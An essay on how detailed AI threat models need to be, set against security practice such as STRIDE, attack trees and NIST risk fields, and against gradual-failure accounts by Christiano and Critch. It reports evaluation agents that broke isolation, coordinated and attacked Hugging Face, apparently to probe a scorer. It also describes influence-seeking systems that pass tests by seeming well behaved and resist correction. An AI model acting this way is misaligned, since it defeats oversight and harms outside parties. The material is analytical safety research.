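# How concrete a threat model must be to guide AI safety work

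## What a threat model is, and why gradual failure stories are called vague

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write threat models to decide which protections a system needs. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, borrowed it for accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Some of those accounts describe a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing power. Others, which critics call vague, describe people gradually losing influence over their institutions without any attack.

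Two short descriptions, both invented for illustration, show what the complaint is about. One concerns an ordinary web service:

> A thief buys a list of passwords leaked from other sites and runs a program that tries them on an online shop's login page. Some customers have reused a password, so the program gets into their accounts, and the thief orders goods on their saved cards. The shop limits login attempts from any one network address, but the thief spreads the attempts over thousands of addresses.

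The other is a gradual AI failure, on the pattern of a story that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told in 2019:

> Agencies, banks and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which they train to improve easily measured things such as cases closed, complaints avoided and quarterly profit. The numbers improve while the things they were meant to measure slowly get worse. Managers do not notice because they are watching the numbers. By the time they do, the institutions depend on the systems too heavily to go back.

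An engineer who reads about the shop knows who acts, what the customers could lose, the order of events, and why the existing protection fails. With those details, it is easy to think of remedies, such as refusing passwords that appear on leaked lists or asking for a second proof of identity before charging a saved card.

The gradual description includes a mechanism (training towards a measure that only partly tracks what people want) and a reason why nobody notices the decline. But it doesn't specify which agency and decisions are involved, who could have switched the system off, which audit or appeal should have caught the decline, or whether the process takes three years or thirty. It also covers the most important step, after which nobody can go back, in only half a sentence.

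The missing parts have names. An asset is the thing of value that someone could lose or damage; Cisco's *What Is Threat Modeling?*, a vendor's introduction, gives account data and the reliable functioning of a system as examples. A pathway is the ordered series of steps from a starting condition to the harm. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop or limit one of those steps, like the shop's limit on login attempts. (Security texts call it a "control", a word that AI safety writers need for the steering of a system.)

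A hazard is a source of possible harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) used the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. In the gradual description, awareness is the first safeguard that people lose.

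For AI, the hazard is often something a model can do or tends to do. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats a model's knowledge of biological weapons as the hazard, the release of a pathogen as the event, and mass injury as the consequence. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. In the gradual description, where that line is drawn affects the remedy. Retraining the system is the remedy if the hazard is its tendency to push up whatever number it was trained on, but will not help much if the hazard is the managers' habit of judging themselves by that number.

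### With an adversary and without

Only the shop has an attacker, and under one common use of the term "threat model", the gradual description would not qualify for that reason alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper mostly by staff of the organisation SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling broadly as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the result would be. A risk model is the resulting scenario together with its estimate. They reserve "threat modelling" for the part of risk modelling where the pathway usually includes an adversary who means to do harm, such as a cyber criminal or a terrorist group.

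The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* similarly, as a form of risk assessment that covers the attack and defense sides of, for example, an application or a piece of data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead because, Chin reports, its drafters thought "threat modelling" already had a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

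Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "threat model" to mean any systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. His own model consists of three claims, which he argues for separately: that AI will cause several harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment; that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms; and that the result will be large enough to count as a catastrophe or lead to one. Attackers cause some of these harms. He calls others systemic, meaning that they come from the actions of many agents rather than from a single acute event.

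Bales also states three assumptions without defending them: no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. The model depends on these assumptions, and a reader who rejects one knows exactly where the disagreement lies.

NIST uses the term in both the narrower and the wider sense. Touzet and colleagues cite it in a footnote for the wider sense, and NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) does allow a threat model to include human error, equipment faults and natural disasters. For a threat without an adversary, though, the analyst must identify the scale of the effects, the time frame and the types of asset affected, and if possible cite a published description of a similar case as a reference point.

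Several items on that list are vague or missing in the gradual description, and these gaps are unrelated to its lack of an attacker. The scale could be one country or all of them, and the asset is only "the things the numbers stood for". There is no time frame and no anchoring case.

An attacker makes a threat model easier to specify, because the writer has to give the attacker a goal, some means and a target, and most of the pathway follows from those. Without an attacker, the writer has to supply the same detail some other way and can easily forget to. The wide sense of "threat model", which includes accounts without an attacker, is therefore the better one for AI. Excluding those accounts by definition would not show how good they are.

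### Who makes the complaint

Chin finds that writers mostly discuss the risk of human extinction from AI in comparatively vague terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. This criticism applies to accounts of sudden takeover as well as gradual failure.

Two papers from 2026 criticize accounts of gradual failure. One of them, *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their part in each. It credits both accounts with covering domains that more technological accounts neglect, but attributes many of their omissions to "insufficient elaboration of the very domains they add".

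*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the milder criticism that, even for military systems alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. The paper suggests that once the concept is clearer, forecasting from time series or long-running studies might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects arrive. Researchers would have to decide which quantity to track before starting such a study.

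The same paper lists the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, which are to distinguish helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, find the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measure which interventions work. These gaps are similar to the ones critics identify.

### What the missing detail costs

Kaplan and Garrick offer a more exact way to put the problem. A risk analysis, in their scheme, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

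R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They rejected the familiar formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Instead, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve gives, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

Each scenario on the list is a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. This is harmless as long as the members of a category are similar. But "institutions come to serve measurable proxies" covers both a bank that turns away too many good borrowers for a year and a state whose citizens can no longer change its course. No single value of *x* fits both, so the category has no place on the curve. A category is vague in this sense when its members differ enormously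 in damage and need different safeguards.

The estimate then suffers as well. Touzet and colleagues hold that probabilities mean little without a coherent scenario to attach them to, and they list what a well-formed scenario contains:

- the initiating hazard or threat
- the conditions that must already hold
- the intermediate events in causal order, human actions included
- the points at which existing barriers may succeed or fail
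- the final harm

Without that, an analyst can still describe a risk in words. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative assessments generally go no further than calling a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk.

The opposite defect is just as common. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much harm to expect.

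### Development model and risk model

Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides, cuts the material differently. He works on making AI systems do what people intend, and for him a threat model has two halves. A development model explains how people come to build AGI, by which he means a powerful AI system of unspecified strength. A risk model explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. (His "risk model" is only a scenario. It carries no estimate of likelihood, as a risk model in the sense of Touzet and colleagues does.)

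Shah then gives an example with one half missing: the old worry about a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks whatever action scores highest by its own measure of value. The example includes the risk half, since such an agent would seek power and resources and try to survive. Researchers can therefore propose remedies, such as agents that optimise only mildly or learn their goals from human behaviour. But nothing explains how anyone would come to build a utility maximiser, so Shah leaves open how likely the risk is.

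Large neural networks trained on language or by trial and error have the opposite problem. They could plausibly lead to AGI, but without a story of what goes wrong, he has no remedies to propose. His own candidate threat model includes both a plausible path to AGI and a story of what goes wrong. Networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. From this he derives remedies to try, including adversarial training to search for such cases and a safe fallback policy for unfamiliar situations.

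The development half of the gradual description is fairly solid, because training a system to raise a measured number is ordinary practice. The problem lies between the halves, in explaining how a particular institution comes to rely on the system and why it cannot stop. Shah's scheme has no separate place for that step, which matters much more when the danger comes from people's dependence on the system than when the system is dangerous by itself.

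### Three tests of usability

Shah judges a threat model by what it lets people do. Development models make solutions apply to real systems, and risk models help people find solutions. Extending this standard beyond researchers gives three tests.

1. Does the account change what a researcher studies?
2. Does it change what someone builds, or withdraws from use?
3. Does it change what a regulator requires?

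The shop description easily passes the second test. It could pass the third if a regulator made shops ask for a second proof of identity. It probably fails the first, because security researchers know this attack well. That is a minor fault, since an account needs to pass only one test to be useful to somebody.

The gradual description passes the first test only weakly, by persuading people that the subject deserves study. Bales initially asks for no more than this. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who look for ways a mission could fail that are plausible enough to explore or mitigate, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. The description fails the other two tests because there is no identifiable system to withdraw and nobody in particular to withdraw it, and because agencies, banks and companies answer to different regulators under different laws.

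Adding a little detail makes the description much more useful, even if the mechanism stays the same and there is still no attacker. Suppose the description began: "A benefits agency lets a system decide which claimants owe money, and judges it by the amount of debt it raises." A researcher could then compare the debts raised with those that survive an appeal. The agency could hold back every notice until a member of staff had checked it, and a regulator could require the agency to publish the share of debts that appeals overturn.

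### Vague, false and improbable

Critics sometimes confuse three separate charges: that an account is vague, that it is false, and that it describes something improbable. One of these can be true of an account without the others.

If the shop already refuses leaked passwords, the description of the thief is false, and an engineer can find that out in an afternoon because the description is so definite. Nobody can check the gradual description this way, because an example of a well-run agency doesn't refute it and an example of a badly run one confirms very little.

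A precise account can also describe something very unlikely. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail. In the table, the probability that at least one person receives a dose of 1 mr or more from fallout during a 1,000-mile shipment is 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 85,000. For a dose a million times larger, the probability is 1.69 × 10⁻⁶.

The vagueness of a gradual failure story is a poor reason to think it won't happen. A category is at least as probable as any single scenario in it, so the broad story is more likely to come true in some form than any detailed version of it.

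Kaplan and Garrick discuss an extreme case. A critic of a well-known reactor safety study was worried about scenarios that nobody had thought of, rather than those on the study's list. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the criticism and added a category called "other", with its own probability. Part of the evidence for that probability is that no such event has happened yet, since any that had would already be on the list. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability of events that nobody has described. Similarly, someone can reasonably think gradual failure is likely without specifying how it would happen. But engineers can only take general precautions against "other", such as building thicker walls and preparing an evacuation plan.

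## The security view: name the attacker, the asset, the path and the failed safeguard

Security engineers try to leave as few threats as possible unspecified, because general precautions cost money and may protect the wrong thing. They also distrust a bare claim that something is secure. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that the word means little until someone has answered "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?". For example, a safe that takes ten minutes to break into may be good enough in a shop with an alarm but useless in an empty house.

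The argument for demanding detail is that a software team can think of far more threats than it can prevent, so it has to choose among them. The University of Wisconsin's *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a course chapter, advises students to rank threats by likelihood times impact (the product that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted) and then to weigh how hard each remedy would be. A team may sensibly fix a small threat with one line of code and leave a larger one alone if the fix is complicated and likely to introduce new bugs. A threat without details can't be ranked this way, because nobody can say how hard it would be to fix.

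The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by fifteen practitioners, including Braiterman, Shostack and Marcil, lists "Admiration for the Problem" among the habits that spoil threat modeling. The phrase means stopping too early, and someone impatient with gradual failure stories could apply it to them.

### Four questions about a library website

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for a security team at Microsoft and later wrote a textbook on it, organises the work around four questions. A small invented system for a town library can illustrate them. Readers reserve books online by entering a card number, a PIN and a title. The website stores each reservation, and every morning a program prints a list for the librarian.

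"What are we working on?" comes first, and engineers often answer it with a data-flow diagram. Here round brackets mark the library's own code, square brackets mark people, double bars mark stored data, and dotted lines mark trust boundaries:

```
[reader] --> ┊ (website) --> ||reservations|| --> (list program) ┊ --> [librarian]
```

*Threat Modeling: What, Why, and How?* (Shostack, 2017) defines a trust boundary as enclosing what the team directly controls. Whatever crosses it from outside deserves suspicion, so the arrow from the reader to the website gets the most attention. The wording of the question also limits the job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" tempts a team to reopen all its finished work.

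Then the team asks, "What can go wrong?" Anyone who runs out of ideas can use STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property the system should have.

| Threat | Property at stake | On the library's website | A usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone reserves books under another reader's card number | A PIN or a second proof of identity |
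| Tampering | Integrity | Someone moves up the queue for a popular novel | Permissions on the stored data |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A reader denies having made a reservation | A secure log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A neighbour finds out what a reader borrows | Encryption |
| Denial of service | Availability | A prankster reserves every copy of every book | A quota for each reader |
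| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A reader cancels other people's reservations, as only staff may do | Checks on permissions and input |

The team goes through all six for each part of the diagram, including the arrows. How much a flaw matters depends on the system. Shostack worries more about a payroll application that cannot tell its users apart than about a web comic with the same flaw.

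The team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. For example, if the library's form asks for a date of birth that nobody uses, deleting the question eliminates one thing that could leak. Shostack reports that 80–90% of the issues organisations find with him are reasonably straightforward to fix.

Answering the last question, "Did we do a good job?", is partly mechanical and partly a matter of judgement. For the mechanical part, the team checks that the diagram matches the code and that every threat it found has an entry in the bug list.

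An engineer who tried this on the gradual failure story would get stuck at the start, with no diagram to draw.

### Why Shostack does not start from the attacker

Shostack has argued for most of his career against starting threat modelling with "thinking like an attacker". People often sum up the practice in those words, and some practitioners teach it that way. Guidance from Tufts University, for example, recommends a group who know the system and "are prepared to think like attackers".

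In his 2008 magazine column *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, he described starting from the assets, the attackers or the design of the software. He wrote that starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, physical limits and weapons that take a long time to develop, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He also doubted that thinking like an attacker is a reproducible process that people can be trained in, whereas he said everyone in software knows how to draw a diagram on a whiteboard. In 2017 he added that a team should be able to say what it is working on, but may find it harder to list attackers and assumptions.

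In a 2008 post on the blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack accepted encouraging software engineers to learn to think like an attacker, but called demanding it counterproductive. He said most of them had never learned how, however often he advised them to. John Kelsey defended the advice in a comment, saying it gets designers to stop looking for reasons why an attack is impossible, a habit he had seen over and over, and start looking for reasons why it is possible.

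Kelsey has a point, since a diagram shows people where to look but doesn't make them suspicious. An attacker is also implicit in even the most system-centred method. Engineers in a Microsoft security group explain in an article on threat modelling that ordinary users may never run into a given flaw, but an attacker can deliberately set up the rare conditions that trigger it.

Security analysis can begin with a system, so the first thing to add to the gradual failure story is a description of a particular agency's system and what that agency controls.

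### The cheapest way into a safe

Schneier's attack trees start from an attacker's goal, such as opening a safe. The goal sits at the top, and below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it will open easily later. Only learning the combination divides further, because the thief may find it written down or get it from somebody. *Analysis of Attack Trees* (Kuipers, 2020) redraws the tree with four ways to get the combination from a person who knows it: threats, blackmail, eavesdropping and bribery.

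Most points on the tree are OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the victim to say the combination during it. The cost of an attack then follows from two rules:

cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch

cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

Slides from UNC's *Intro to Threat Modeling* (2025) apply the second rule to a burglar who wants to enter a house. Copying the key requires a $20 photograph and a $500 3D printer, for a total of $520. Stealing the key is cheaper, at $50. Another way of opening the same door costs only $10, so that is the cost of opening it, however hard the key is to copy or steal.

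On Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would now have to be $80,000. The cost of the attack rises to only $60,000, because the thief switches to the next cheapest method, which is presumably to hire thugs and make threats:

before: min(20,000; 60,000; …) = $20,000

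after: min(80,000; 60,000; …) = $60,000

The pay rise helped only until bribery became as expensive as threats. A defender with more money to spend should now protect the employee from threats, then check the tree again to see which branch has become the cheapest. The tree also shows when to stop adding protection. Schneier says that if the contents are worth $100,000, the owner need only worry about attacks that cost less.

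The same reasoning can show that people are worrying about the wrong threat. Users of the e-mail encryption program PGP used to argue about whether a key should have 1,024 or 2,048 bits. Schneier's attack tree for PGP includes many easier ways to read a message, such as pointing a hidden camera at the screen, so key length hardly matters.

These prices are meaningful only if the attacker is specified. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and may accept the risk of jail, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. *An Alternative*, a book excerpt published by O'Reilly, makes the same point about its own figures, which assume that the attacker has to hire other people. An attack by a skilled intruder working alone would be better measured in hours than in dollars.

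Attack trees also have gaps. In *$3.2 Million Jewelry Store Theft*, Schneier quotes his earlier complaint that threat modelling is mostly ad hoc, with people thinking of threats until they run out and then being surprised by an attacker. His favourite example is a band of art thieves in California who ignored the locks on people's doors and cut through the walls with a chainsaw. The tree for entering a building in Shostack's 2014 textbook chapter, also called *Attack Trees*, does include going through a wall, with a sledgehammer or a truck. Trees improve as people add such attacks, but the improvement comes after someone has suffered a loss.

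Two details in these later treatments make trees more useful for harm without an attacker. Shostack recommends putting an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the top, but he notes that some trees start from a "problematic state" instead. "The agency can no longer withdraw the system" would be such a state, and its branches could include a lost paper procedure or a contract without an exit clause. Kuipers describes a sequential AND node, whose steps must happen in a fixed order. Schneier's original version could not show order, which is a serious gap for any account of gradual change.

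### What a full risk assessment has to state

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) breaks a risk into a longer set of fields. It lets organisations choose their own method, but the fields show what a careful security analyst expects to find. They are easy to fill in for the online shop from the first example.

| Field | The online shop |
|---|---|
| Threat source, with its intent, capability and targeting | A thief who wants goods, has leaked passwords and looks for shops that save cards |
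| Threat event | A program tries the passwords on the login page |
| Vulnerability, with its severity | Some customers reuse passwords |
| Predisposing condition | The shop keeps cards on file |
| Safeguards, with their effectiveness | A limit on attempts from one address, which the thief gets around |
| Likelihood | The chance that a thief tries this within a year, and the chance that it then does harm |
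| Impact | Fraudulent orders, refunds and lost customers |

The thief's use of thousands of addresses is an example of what NIST calls threat shifting, in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method. The best reason to treat attackers separately from events like power cuts is that attackers adapt to safeguards.

The guide counts human errors, equipment faults and disasters as threat sources, as well as attackers, and NIST's later guidance does the same. NIST calls equipment failures "structural", but it means failures such as a broken disk, not harm that arises from the incentives of many actors. Several sources can produce the same event. A server may go down because of a hostile attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure, and its users will notice no difference.

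When there is no attacker, the analyst cannot assess intent, capability or targeting, and has to estimate likelihood from historical evidence or other data. The other fields still apply. Vulnerabilities may lie in how an organisation is run, including poor communication within an agency or dependence on a particular supplier. Safeguards may also become less effective as technology and working practices change. Where an organisation depends heavily on a system, the guide suggests redesigning the work so that people can work around the system when it fails. This is a good starting point for anyone worried about institutions that cannot go back to earlier ways of working.

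NIST lets an analyst start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities, and each route should lead to the same fields. But the starting point can bias the result and hide some risks, so the guide recommends a second pass from a different direction. An agency that first asked "who might attack our debt system?" could then ask "what would a wrong debt do to a claimant?"

### The rule in machine-learning security

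Researchers who study attacks on machine learning adopted a similar discipline after repeated failures. They had discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Many groups published defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues, 2019) set out rules for testing defences, including that anyone who claims robustness must state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

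For an image classifier, the goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The adversary may know everything about the model, including the defence, or may see only its answers. A common way to state the capability is a limit on how far the altered picture x′ may differ from the original x:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose a threat model for an image classifier lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. The claim "our classifier is robust" then means that no change within ε makes the classifier give a wrong answer, and a single counterexample refutes it. A threat model this precise can be easy to test and still describe the wrong threat, because a real attacker could ignore the limit and put a sticker on the object.

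### The standard applied to AI

Misuse of AI fits the security format well because it involves an attacker. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or other attackers use AI. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, make these estimates starting from AI systems' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A simulation combines the estimates and carries their uncertainty through to the result.

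This goes beyond the bare capability scores that Touzet and colleagues complained about. The weakest part is estimating what criminals will manage in practice from a benchmark score, which still depends on judgement. But the estimate is explicit, so a critic can dispute it without rejecting the whole model. The models also help defenders decide where to add safeguards, since a step that AI makes much easier is a natural place for one.

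An incident in July 2026 is a harder case because the attackers were AI agents. OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI, the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

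So the reports name an actor, a probable goal, a victim and the safeguard that failed, which was the isolation of the agents. They also show how late the correction came. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were the likely culprits. Anyone running a similar evaluation now knows to check whether isolated agents can reach one another.

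The threat source field is awkward to fill in, though. For Hugging Face this was a hostile attack, while for OpenAI it was a failure to contain its own test, which belongs under human error or faulty equipment. NIST's scheme can include both, because a scenario may have several sources, but each entry suggests a different remedy and puts a different organisation in charge of it. The investigators also had 70,000 messages to read after the event, whereas a threat model has to name the actor and the failing safeguard before such evidence exists.

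### What the method takes for granted

All these methods need a system with a defined boundary. Shostack writes that some practitioners fear threats that appear only when one looks at the whole system, so they study larger and larger systems, over which they have less and less influence. The results can be interesting, even fundamental, but a smaller share of the analysis leads to action. An account of agencies, banks and companies all drifting at once is an extreme example. Reducing it to one benefits agency makes it possible to draw the diagram, but leaves out whatever the institutions do to one another.

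The method also needs someone with the authority to answer "What are we going to do about it?" by changing the design, paying for a safeguard or accepting the risk on everyone's behalf. The library and the agency each have such a person, but nobody has that authority over a whole economy.

Finally, people have to agree on what they are protecting. The owner of the safe knows its contents are worth $100,000. NIST counts anything an organisation values as an asset, including its reputation, but this lets the organisation decide what each asset is worth. A benefits agency that judges its system by the amount of debt raised may record a wrongful debt as income, while the claimant billed for it has lost a month's rent.

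Another difficulty is that NIST's definition of a threat covers only harm through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. None of these occurs when an agency bills the wrong people using a system it bought, configured and runs as intended. An analyst could check the agency's diagram against all six STRIDE categories and find at most one problem, under repudiation, if officials can later deny that anyone made the decision.

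## The structural view: harm without an attacker

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the usual categories of AI risk leave out harms like the agency's wrongful bills.

At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, usually out of malice, as when a criminal automates phishing messages. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition that influence people's decisions. A technology can change these for the worse even if it works perfectly and everyone who uses it means well.

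Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Its schedules interlocked, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as they should and nobody had misused them.

The categories matter because they suggest different remedies. To prevent misuse, a government can take away a malicious person's motive or access. To prevent an accident, a company can hire more careful engineers. But changing any one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

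The structural view gives the best reason not to require a threat model to name a culprit. Security engineers describe an attacker so that defenders can act against them. But if anyone else in the same job would have made the same decision, replacing the person who made it achieves nothing, and defenders who use a threat model centred on that person will work on the wrong problem.

Having no culprit can be a claim about blame or about causes, though. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point is about causes, not blame. A manager may behave badly and still be so easy to replace that firing them would not lower the risk.

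One of their examples is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

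The crash had a structural cause, yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe can identify the company, the safeguard that failed, who disabled it, and why. So an account of harm without an attacker can be as specific as the description of the online shop.

AI can also create such pressures. A nuclear state deters attacks by making sure enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. If AI helped a rival track its submarines and missiles, the state might feel it had to escalate first in a crisis. A war could follow in which no AI system did any of the fighting. Regulation and liability law can change people's incentives within a country, although regulators often lack the resources and competence. No authority can impose a solution between countries.

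### Easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes two failures that he considers more realistic than a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. The gradual description of agencies, banks and companies is based on the first failure, which appears in part I.

Part I depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the helper can't quickly measure whether the advice was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can persuade Bob and how well they can help him.

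Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to make this worse. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. Eventually it would do this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. He gives similar examples of companies that pursue profit, investors who want their money to have an impact, and legislators who want to look as if they are solving problems.

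For a while, people correct these problems by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. As the systems become more complex, making these corrections becomes too hard for human reasoning and also comes to depend on trial and error towards something measurable. Large attempts at reform then meet resistance from millions of systems that are all pursuing simple goals. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

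Christiano explains that nobody can go back because the job of correcting the systems passes to more systems of the same kind. But he doesn't say which corrections a particular police force would hand over first, or who would decide to do it.

Part II adds something like an attacker. Training tries out huge numbers of policies (ways for a system to behave) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such policies. He worries that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

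People could try to weed out influence-seeking systems, but any test for good behaviour also rewards the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Once the systems can outthink people, the tests have to be automated, and the automated tests may become influence-seeking themselves. If people stop every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Eventually many systems fail together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and people cannot recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces do not follow it.

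An engineer could put part II into the security format, with an influence-seeking system as the actor and a test of its behaviour as the safeguard that fails. Unlike the thief, this actor comes out of an organisation's own training process, so the organisation should look there for a remedy. Part I does not fit the format, because its systems still pursue the targets people gave them.

### A process that carries on whoever takes part

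In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who gets distracted soon rejoins the others, and it makes little difference who is walking in front.

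The main story is about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's finances and communications and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate less start to fall behind, so the others automate too.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web.
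4. Human-managed banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
5. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Their own board members can't tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. It is hard to bring a legal case against them, because antitrust law judges companies by the welfare of consumers.
6. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on their facilities too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

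Critch then changes some of the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or lose importance. Competitive pressure drives every version to the same ending. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps bringing a system back on course, as a thermostat does.

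The variations are a good reason not to rely on a single precise story. A regulator who prepared only for the loss of bank records would not be ready for the version in which the banks keep up.

They also lead to a different kind of remedy. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give every AI system and company a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch wants both, but says people still have to work out how much pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

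However, the variations are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch chose the changes and wrote the endings. A better test would be for a sceptic to choose an obstacle, such as a law making directors personally liable for decisions they can't explain, and for economists to work out whether competition would overcome it.

The stories also mix two causes of harm, competition and badly designed software. The companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody deliberately chose. If a company's software reliably did what its shareholders wanted, the company could join the same web, compete just as hard and still spend its profits on things that people value. Bad design may therefore contribute as much to the harm as competition does.

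### Institutions that stop needing people

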